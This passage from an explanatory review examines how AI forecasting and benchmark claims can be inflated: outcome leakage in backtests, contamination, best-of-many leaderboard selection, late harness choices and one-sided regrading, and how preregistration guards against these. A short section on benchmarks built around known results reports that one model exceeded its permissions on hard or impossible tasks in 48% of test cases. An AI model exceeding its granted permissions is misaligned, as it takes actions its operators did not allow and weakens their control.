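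Zhang and Stadie then looked for leakage in commercial models and found the clearest case in GPT-5.5. They asked it about past events and compared its answers with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over those models was 0.078 Brier points greater on questions from just before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions from just after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff.

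Five other models looked suspicious on the usual check but showed no significant leakage after adjustment for recent knowledge. The tests could not reliably detect leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10, so these models may still have small ones.

### Freezing the past

An archive that nobody can edit is the most direct fix for searches that leak later information. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses one built from about 18 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026. The software checks the exact time of every post before a model can see it. The questions come from Polymarket, another betting site, so the testers can also compare each forecast with the market's price on the same date.

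Ye and colleagues ran nine open models with and without the archive. Reading old posts improved the Brier score of eight of them, and the best result went from 0.234 to 0.179. Search can therefore help a forecaster even when it can't reveal the answer. But it made forecasts worse on questions such as whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and the models were usually right about this without the archive, but posts by excited fans misled them.

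The archive does not prevent a model from recalling events it learned about in training. All nine models were older than the events in the test, but testing a newer model would require newer events and an archive extended to cover them. Ye and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and half of the forecasts were for markets that closed within about three weeks of the chosen date.

Ye and colleagues also used the outcomes to select questions. An automated judge rated how well the old posts supported the answer that turned out to be correct, and they kept only markets with strong evidence. That makes sense for studying how models use evidence, but it favours questions on which searching helps. They also balanced the set so that 106 of the 216 answers were yes, although only 17% of the resolved markets had resolved yes. Someone who always said 17% would average 0.141 on the original markets,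 better than any of the nine models did on the balanced set. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how these models would do on Polymarket itself.

Other frozen collections have similar gaps. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, saved web pages before its questions resolved, but its system still ranks them with today's Google. Researchers can keep later information out of a model's weights by training it only on old text. But in tests by Qian and colleagues, small models trained this way did no better than chance on economic facts, even those from before their cutoffs.

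### Live contests

A live contest asks about events that have not happened yet, so the outcome cannot leak to the forecasters. The best known is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 250 "market" questions from forecasting and betting sites and 250 "dataset" questions that software generates from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. AI forecasts are compared with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

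In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. In spring 2026 the superforecasters led by 0.017, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a gap the institute estimated at about a year of AI progress.

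In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. A high p-value means that the data do not show a clear difference between two forecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good.

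The human forecasts in this comparison came from 39 superforecasters, who made them once, in July 2024. The latest models had answered none of the same questions, so the institute compared the two groups by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the questions. It warned that this method becomes less reliable over time, and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, but in 2024 had worked mostly alone and updated little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. *Not So Fast* also pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 (the maximum is 1) with the market prices in its prompts. The model may have done little more than copy those prices.

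### Did anyone beat the market price?

Every ForecastBench entrant can see a market price for each market question, as the superforecasters could. In August, Dominus (2026) asked in *The Copier Line* whether any entrant had improved on those prices. Of 527 entrants, 442 were significantly worse than the market. A few entrants out of 527 will look good by luck, so Dominus allowed for the number of tests and found that none was reliably better.

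Some of the losses were large. The contest converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On market questions, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without seeing the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

The comparison put entrants at a slight disadvantage, because ForecastBench measures them against the price on the day forecasts are due, while the price in their prompts is ten days older. The newer price had an average Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so an entrant could improve on the older price without beating the newer one. Dominus also compared the published index with the older price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying that price would have.

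Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with leads of 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points. Each lead would be statistically significant if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argued that testing them alone was fair because other people had singled out both entrants before the analysis. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it was already doing well in the same contest, so its lead is partly a result picked after the fact. The best test would be the system's record on questions that resolved after the July announcement.

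When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute answered that entrants have search tools and can find the current price, so the price on the due date is the right standard. It does not appear to have published a reply to his wider objection, though it had already disclosed the advantage of seeing prices before he wrote. Dominus accepts the finding of parity and objects mainly to how other people use it. The best AI system may forecast about as well as the superforecasters did, even if most entrants add nothing to the price they were given.

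Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. Its explanations referred to market prices. A company with a question that no market covers, such as whether its main supplier will fail, would have no price to give the system.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a separate series in which AI forecasters, or bots, compete with a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros. People and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so their scores need no adjustment for difficulty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores, where zero would be a tie.

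| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result was very close (p = 0.935), but the bot team included only the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot.

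Bots have done better in another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI forecasters equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, but thought the open problem was how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election.

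ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests measure people in different ways, but in both, the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-term public questions. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than any single backtest, though they cover specially built systems and not every model a person might use.

### How far a backtest predicts live performance

Backtests produced claims of this kind much earlier. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety called their report *LLMs are superhuman forecasters*. As El Lahib and colleagues note, it relied on date-limited search. In the same year, the Pros beat the bots in the first Metaculus tournament, and their lead was still large in mid-2025. The systems, questions and human opponents were different, so these results are not a clean test of the report's claim. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a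 review of its own research, Metaculus says that several papers have used backtests to claim that AI beats superforecasters, and that it does not regard them as conclusive.

The most useful evidence would compare one system's score in a backtest with its score in a live contest on similar questions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The closest substitutes are estimates of how much leaked information about outcomes can improve a score.

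| Evidence | Improvement in Brier score | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| El Lahib and colleagues, pages that leak compared with clean pages | 0.134 | Only questions with a page that revealed the answer |
| Zhang and Stadie, GPT-5.5 around its cutoff | 0.078 | May overstate the gain per question |
| Zhang and Stadie, planted answers | 0.024 on average | They chose the size of the leak |

All three are larger than the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI in spring 2026. An ordinary backtest cannot show that a system matches superforecasters, because a modest leak would be enough to reverse the result. If the tester has ruled out leaks as large as the one El Lahib and colleagues found, a backtest can still support a claim about a much larger difference, such as that a model forecasts better than someone who always says 50%.

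Comparing two models in the same backtest is safer only if both have the same access to the outcomes. A newer model has usually trained on later text, which may include the outcomes of events that the older model had to predict. The newer model's better score would then look like progress in forecasting, even if it came from recall.

Luck can also favour the wrong system, even without any leak. Suppose the answers to 100 questions about 2025 all depend on who wins the 2024 American election, and each candidate has an even chance. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A reckless one treats one candidate's win as certain and scores either 0 (perfect) or 1 (the worst possible). If several reckless systems take part, one of them will probably come first. A tester can expose such a system by repeating the backtest from a different date, when other events decide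 the answers.

A tester could make part of the missing comparison with fairly little work. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known. Running one of those models again on the same questions, with date-limited search, would show how much its score improves when the web already contains the answers. That model could not have memorised the answers, so measuring the effect of memorisation would require testing a successor trained after the events.

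## Benchmark scores and choices made after seeing results

A benchmark resembles a prospective test in that its makers usually write the questions and answer key before they test a model. But people often see scores before they decide which version of the model to report, what software to run it with, and what to do about disputed answers. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, much as outcomes can leak into a backtest.

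### Test questions in the training data

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) sorts the problems called *contamination* by the remedy that fails against each. In direct contamination, the training data contains the test questions and their answers. Keeping them secret would have prevented this, but secrecy does not prevent derivative or distributional contamination. In derivative contamination, the questions never leaked, but the training data contains the material they were based on. In distributional contamination, the questions are new but follow such a familiar pattern that a model can answer them without the reasoning they were meant to test.

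Direct contamination can reverse a ranking. For *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then got all of them right, while OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o mini got 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. The small model's 26-point drop overstates the effect of memorisation, because the new questions seem to have been harder. It had scored about 10 points lower on them even before the extra training, which leaves about 16 points due to memorisation.

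Measurements on ordinary benchmarks have found smaller gaps or none. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 secret ones. The 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions, the opposite of what contamination would produce. However, the public questions may be harder, and *AusClinBench* states that the comparison is not a test of contamination.

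*GIM* (2026) compared ability estimates from public and private questions for 47 model configurations. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public questions. This is good evidence that no model had an unusual advantage on the public questions, but weaker evidence that the models had no advantage at all. Such estimates usually adjust for question difficulty. If the difficulty ratings came from the same models' answers, memorization that helped every model equally would make the public questions look easier without raising the ability estimates.

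A more direct method is to hide part of a test question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all filled in the hidden part much more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated questions. Recent models therefore probably remember some public questions, but this method does not measure how much that raises their scores.

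These results don't give a standard discount for all public benchmarks. For a particular benchmark, testers can use a model trained before the questions appeared, as they do in backtests. If that model shows the same gap, the cause is difficulty rather than memory.

### The best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models by having people type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

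Suppose that 27 versions are equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability that all 27 scores are less than *x* standard deviations above the true level is Φ(*x*)^27, where Φ(*x*) is the probability for a single score. This reaches one half when Φ(*x*) is about 0.975, so the median best score is about 1.95 standard deviations too high. The average is slightly higher, because the best score is occasionally far above the rest:

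expected best score = ∫ *x* · 27 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^26 d*x* ≈ 2.00 standard deviations above the true level

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a company that publishes only the best of its 27 scores should expect to gain about 20 points without improving anything. The expected gain is 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three versions, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of 100. The gain is usually smaller on a fixed exam, because all the versions answer the same questions and share any luck in how those questions were chosen.

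In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, picking the best of ten versions raised the expected score by about 100 points, which by the same arithmetic implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. On a real leaderboard, part of that spread would come from real differences in quality, and releasing the best version would be ordinary engineering. The company should then collect new votes for the chosen version and report the new score, because the original score is inflated by the luck that helped that version win.

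Singh and colleagues propose that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. The first proposal would do more, because even the best score among three equally capable versions is inflated. With all 27 scores, readers could see how far the winner scored above the others.

The companies also learned from the Arena's data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore become specialised in the kind of question a leaderboard's users ask, even if the questions change every day.

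### A setup chosen late

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. It needed a special test setup to do so (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to a statement by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gave only the 100% figure.

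OpenAI developed the special setup after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the low score puzzled staff, who then examined the model's attempts. They found that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they let the model keep its reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, its score on the public games almost tripled.

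| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup is meant for comparing models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted setup measures what a model can do with memory features its developer designed. The 70.3% score on the standard setup can therefore support a claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is better or worse than a rival on that setup. The 100% score on the adapted setup supports a claim about the model together with OpenAI's software, which is closer to what customers use, but it cannot support a comparison with a rival that ran without its own developer's features.

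Readers can easily confuse scores from different test setups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the September model, reported a score of 99.9% in its opening paragraph. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to the score's prominence, since the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. People also compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The rise on that setup, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large.

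The adapted setup can reasonably be considered legitimate elicitation. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so they were not designed for these puzzles. A player who forgets every plan after each move will do badly even if they reason well, so the 7.8% score would have been weak evidence that the model lacked some dangerous skill.

OpenAI adopted the settings for GPT-5.6 Sol after seeing a low score, and showed the improvement on public games. ARC Prize later used the same kind of setup to test GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, on unpublished games. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is better evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% because the main choice of setup came before the test. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapted setup, every level scored at least 96.7%, so picking the best one made little difference. With the standard setup,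 scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

One bias remains even when a setup is reasonable. OpenAI looked for problems because GPT-5.6 Sol's score was surprisingly low. If the score had been surprisingly high, OpenAI would have had less reason to look for settings that had unfairly helped the model.

### Marking revised after the results

The same one-sided attention affects marking. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but after consulting the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the reference solutions and Astra's answer proved right in each case. After the final runs, they also noticed that two questions left some conventions unspecified, and they accepted answers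 based on any convention the agents had used.

Rechecking only the failures makes a score too high, even if every correction is sound, because any wrong answers that the markers accepted still count as correct. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and the markers misjudge 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Rechecking the failures can restore the right answers that were rejected, but 10% of each model's wrong answers will still be counted as correct.

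| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really correct | 80 | 20 |
| Score after the first marking | 74 | 26 |
| Score after rechecking only the failures | 82 | 28 |
| Score after rechecking every answer | 80 | 20 |

For the strong model, the first marking rejects 8 right answers and accepts 2 wrong ones. Rechecking the failures corrects the 8 wrongly rejected answers but not the 2 wrongly accepted ones. The new score is too high instead of too low, but it is closer to the truth. For the weak model, the first score was already too high, and rechecking the failures raises it further.

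The bias in *TheoPhysEval* is probably small, because most answers are numbers that an agent is unlikely to guess. A wrong answer would match the key only if the agent and the physicist had made the same mistake. This could happen, particularly because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems. The researchers ran each agent only once under each condition, which is a larger source of uncertainty.

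The effect is potentially much larger in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics benchmarks and attributed only 19 to the model. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty marking. For example, one automatic marker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

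For four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. On the physics part of the exam Humanity's Last Exam, this removed 86 of 202 questions and raised the model's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions with a score of zero would by itself raise the average from 47.3% to about 82%. Flawed questions should be removed, but similar ones may remain among the 104 that nobody checked, where the model's answer could have matched a wrong answer key. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly. That is a reason not to count them as failures, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

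The physicists' results on the other two benchmarks are more convincing because they reviewed every question in the set they audited, regardless of the model's answer, and repaired faulty questions where they could. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter physics, they kept 49 of 50 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. So the conclusion that the published scores were much too low does not depend on rechecking only failures.

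Blind re-marking avoids the problem. Experts first settle the correct answer to each question without seeing any model's response. Someone else then removes the models' names and the original marks and shuffles the responses, and the experts mark them all. This corrects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, and gives markers no chance to favour one model. If marking everything costs too much, the experts can check all the rejected answers and a random sample of the accepted ones. If 2 of 40 sampled answers are wrong, then probably about 5% of all the accepted answers are wrong.

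### Benchmarks built around known results

Sometimes people write a benchmark after learning what a model does well or badly. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test is a sensible way to check whether a known fault has gone, but it is weaker support for OpenAI's broader claim that Astra is its most aligned model, because a new model can avoid a familiar failure and still have others that nobody has written a test for.

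Developers can also choose which existing benchmarks to highlight. Mowshowitz says the graphs in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra were, as always, somewhat selected to make its models look good, though readers could click through to the other results.

Other benchmarks are meant to expose weaknesses. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC-AGI tasks as hard for AI systems and easy for humans. If a benchmark's makers look for tasks that are hard for AI, that choice partly explains a low AI score at launch. For the human comparison, between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every task, but not that a typical person would solve them all. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, whereas OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the benchmark's measure of efficiency.

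Choosing questions because a model failed them can make the model look far weaker than it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It will miss about 100. A critic who builds a benchmark from those can report a score of zero, but on a second try the model would get about 90 of them right. The critic would also collect many questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked wrong.

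Chandra and colleagues avoided this kind of selection. They asked for hard problems but did not reject any for being solvable by AI. They also decided not to write more problems like the one no agent solved, because they wanted their set to represent real research calculations. Their 98% is therefore a better guide to how often Astra succeeds at such work than a score on questions chosen to defeat it, although the organisers mostly invited physicists they knew.

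### Secret questions, fresh questions and dated entries

A secret test set prevents direct contamination as long as it stays secret. Secrecy is hard to guarantee for commercial models, because testers usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers. It also doesn't stop a company from submitting 27 versions and reporting the best.

Outsiders also can't find the mistakes in secret answer keys. Ansari and colleagues could not see the official solutions to CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, so their physicists worked out their own. Graded against these solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions before any repairs, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Letting a few independent experts inspect it would catch mistakes in a secret key without making it public, and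 publishing a hash of the questions and key would reveal any later change.

Fresh questions protect better against memorisation, particularly if their source material is also new. *PHYRD* (2026), a theoretical physics benchmark, plans to add dated problems from newly published research and record each version. But a new set may be harder or easier than the last, so testers can only tell whether a higher score reflects a better model if they run the same models on both. New questions also introduce new errors in the answer key, as *TheoPhysEval* found.

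Dated submissions address choices that the other two remedies do not. In a contest with a deadline, entrants must choose their model and its software before they know the final score. The 2025 ARC Prize contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. With so many entries, the best score probably includes some luck, but luck cannot explain the later rise in the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which Faisal reports went from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winning programs are open source and can run offline, so others can test them without sending the tasks to a company.

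Testers can also commit in advance to how they will interpret a score. On 10 July 2026, before its testers ran any model, *AusClinBench* set out a rule for deciding whether the leading model had passed. The model would pass if the whole margin of error around its score was above 90%, and fail if the whole margin was below 90%. If the margin included 90%, the testers would add questions instead of announcing a result. For example, a model that answered 130 of the 142 questions correctly would score 92%, with a 95% margin of error from about 86% to 95%, so it would neither pass nor fail. This rule prevents the testers from moving the pass mark to suit the result. However, if they could keep adding questions until the margin excluded 90%, they would be more likely to reach a false verdict, like Mayo's researcher who collects data until zero falls outside the margin of error. Limiting the number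 of extensions in the same plan would control that risk.

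## Preregistered experiments

In the Australian clinical benchmark, only the interpretation of the score was fixed in advance. A preregistration fixes most of a study: the hypothesis, what the researchers will measure, how much data they will collect, what they will exclude, and which analysis will answer the question. They usually file the plan on a site such as OSF or AsPredicted before collecting any data, so readers can compare the finished paper with it.

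In a Registered Report, the researchers also send their plan to a journal, where reviewers criticise it while there is still time to change it. If the editors accept the plan, they commit to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow it. Once the data are in, reviewers check that they did. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013.

| Abuse | Preregistration | Registered Report |
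|---|---|---|
| Presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as a prediction | Readers can check the dated plan | Reviewers check the plan before publication |
| Trying several outcomes or analyses and reporting the best ("p-hacking") | Readers can see which analysis came first | Reviewers check this too |
| Collecting data until the result looks good | The plan sets the amount of data or a stopping rule | Reviewers can also ask for a larger sample |
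| Leaving a disappointing study unpublished | The plan leaves a trace, if it is public | The editors have already agreed to publish |
| Designing a test that could hardly fail | Little protection | Reviewers can demand a harder test |
| Running the study first and writing the plan afterwards | Little protection | Little protection, although reviewers may demand changes that make the secret data useless |

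Researchers may still depart from the plan for good reasons, such as a broken instrument, as long as they report the change. They may also explore the data if they label the results as exploratory.

### The record in medicine and psychology

Medicine adopted registration first. The American register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a single American agency. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Registration is a plausible cause of the drop, but treatment had also improved over those decades, which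 made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in the field. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which researchers may attempt because they doubt the original result, but even among those that tested something new, only half had a positive result. Psychologists might also choose the format for their riskier ideas, so bias in the ordinary papers does not necessarily explain the whole gap. Still, a 96% confirmation rate is hard to explain without a good deal of selection.

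Preregistration has a weaker record without a journal's commitment to publish. Vaccaro considers the early evidence encouraging and cites three studies. But in one of them, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but, contrary to expectation, their results were positive about as often and their effects were no smaller.

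In September 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a prominent paper in favour of such practices. John Protzko and colleagues had reported in the journal in November 2023 that new findings in social science replicated very well when laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open methods. They wrote that their analyses were preregistered, but they had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim. According to the retraction notice, they had chosen some of these after seeing data, and the project had originally set out to test something else. The researchers accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other criticisms.

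The retraction removes one piece of evidence that the practices work, but it doesn't show that they fail. It does show that readers can't rely much on the word "preregistered" in a paper until somebody compares the paper with the plan. Critics could find the discrepancy because the project had left dated records.

### One question, 2,430 experiments

Vaccaro discusses experiments in which language models take the place of human participants, for example by playing economic games or answering moral dilemmas. These experiments give researchers even more choices than experiments with people do. Researchers can change the model, the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of retries and how they treat refusals. Each new attempt costs a few cents, and readers usually see only the final version.

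To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro repeated a classic psychology experiment on anchoring. People who are first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres tend to give higher estimates of its length than people who are first asked about 500 kilometres. The usual index divides the difference between the two groups' typical estimates by the difference between the two starting numbers. If the starting numbers are 50 and 150, and the typical estimates are 90 and 130, the index is 40/100 = 0.4. An index of zero means the starting number had no effect. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

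Vaccaro used nine models, three descriptions of the model's role, three distances between the starting numbers, three ways of presenting them, five questions, and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The index ranged from below zero, where the models moved away from the starting number, to above 1, which is stronger than the usual human effect. A researcher could therefore have reported that language models have a human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias, and could even have called the result robust by picking three models from different companies that happened to agree.

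The range alone does not show how models usually behave. With 2,430 noisy results, the highest and lowest would be far apart even if the true effect were the same every time, just as the best of 27 leaderboard scores is too high. Some of the variation may also be real, since models and questions differ. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models are prone to anchoring. The exercise does show that a single version chosen by someone who has seen the others is almost no evidence on that question.

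### A template for AI experiments

Vaccaro proposes a form for preregistering such studies. Most of it would suit a capability claim equally well.

| What the researchers register | What this makes harder |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its settings, and its limits on tokens, time and retries | Switching models, or allowing more computing, after a poor result |
| Every prompt, word for word | Rewording the task until the model succeeds |
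| Earlier trials, including how many prompts and models they tried | Presenting the best of many attempts as the first |
| The main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Picking the most flattering measure |
| The treatment of refusals and unusable answers, and the version and prompt of any AI judge | Adjusting the marking |
| Every variation they will test, with a promise to report them all | Showing only the variations that agree |
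| Rules for any change of design along the way | Inventing a reason for a change after seeing the results |
| What data and code they will share, and a statement that data collection has not begun | Hiding failed runs, or registering late |

The rules for changes let researchers adjust an experiment in ways they planned beforehand. In one of Vaccaro's examples, a team states in advance that it will give the model longer context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and use harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy is above 90%. Because companies sometimes alter a model without changing its name, Vaccaro also recommends recording the date of access and keeping complete logs.

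Under these rules, OpenAI could still have changed the two memory settings that held back GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. It would have had to report the low score as the result of the registered test, then register the new settings and test them on games it had not used to choose those settings.

### Registering predictive models

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) applies preregistration to programs that predict outcomes from data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. As a safeguard, machine-learning researchers already fit several candidate models to one set of examples, choose among them with a second set, and measure the chosen model's accuracy on a third, the test set, which they should use only once.

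This protects against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against a researcher who defines the problem conveniently. Hofman and colleagues describe an attempt to predict how often people will share a social media post. A program can be right almost 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten shares. The same type of model, using the same data, explains only about 35% of the variation in how many shares posts get. Very few posts reach ten shares, and if only 1% do, a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. A researcher who tried both versions might publish only the first and present it as a success.

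Hofman and colleagues recommend registering twice. Before any training, the researchers record the question, the outcome, the data they will use and exclude, the measure of success, and the simpler methods they will compare against. They may check for missing values beforehand, but may not examine how the data relate to the outcome. They register again before opening the test set. If they then adjust the model because the test score disappoints them, the second score is no longer an unbiased estimate, and the record shows that it came second.

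In interviews, machine-learning researchers tried the preregistration form on a practice problem. Without it, several might have reported a misleadingly high accuracy. This is modest support for preregistration, since the interviews covered only one exercise and did not measure whether the final estimates were more accurate.

### Three objections

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. The expense of human participants limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try. If anyone can rerun the study, they argue, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". For the same reason, others think publishing the code is enough.

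Vaccaro answers that low cost makes the problem worse, because it also lets the original researchers try hundreds of versions. Published code reproduces only the version that worked. Reviewers could look for the failed versions themselves, but they have little time, and the researchers already know which ones failed. Horton's point is still good when outsiders can use the same model and actually try other prompts. It is much weaker when the model is secret or retired, and it doesn't apply when the experiment needs 150 people in a laboratory for two months.

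Researchers can also cheat by running every version of an experiment first and then registering the one that worked. Or they can file several contradictory plans and reveal only the one that matches the results, since both OSF and AsPredicted allow plans to stay private at first. Vaccaro's form includes a question about earlier trials, with the caveat that dishonest people can lie about them.

Trying out prompts before registering an experiment does less damage if the final test uses new data. Suppose a team tries 15 prompts that have no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. If the team then registers a prompt that appeared to work and tests it on new questions, the chance of a false success falls back to 5%. If it reuses the old questions, the model will probably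 give much the same answers, so the prompt will probably appear to work again. The plan should therefore name questions that the team has never run, ideally ones that somebody else holds. Outside testers can also register before a model's release, when they cannot yet have tried it.

The third complaint is that plans discourage exploration, and many surprising model behaviours were found by accident. Under preregistration, researchers can still report such discoveries, but they should label them as unplanned and then test them in a new study. A more practical worry is that one registered version of an experiment is as arbitrary as any other. Vaccaro suggests registering a range of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results. For an experiment like the one on anchoring, that would be far more informative than any single version.

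### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

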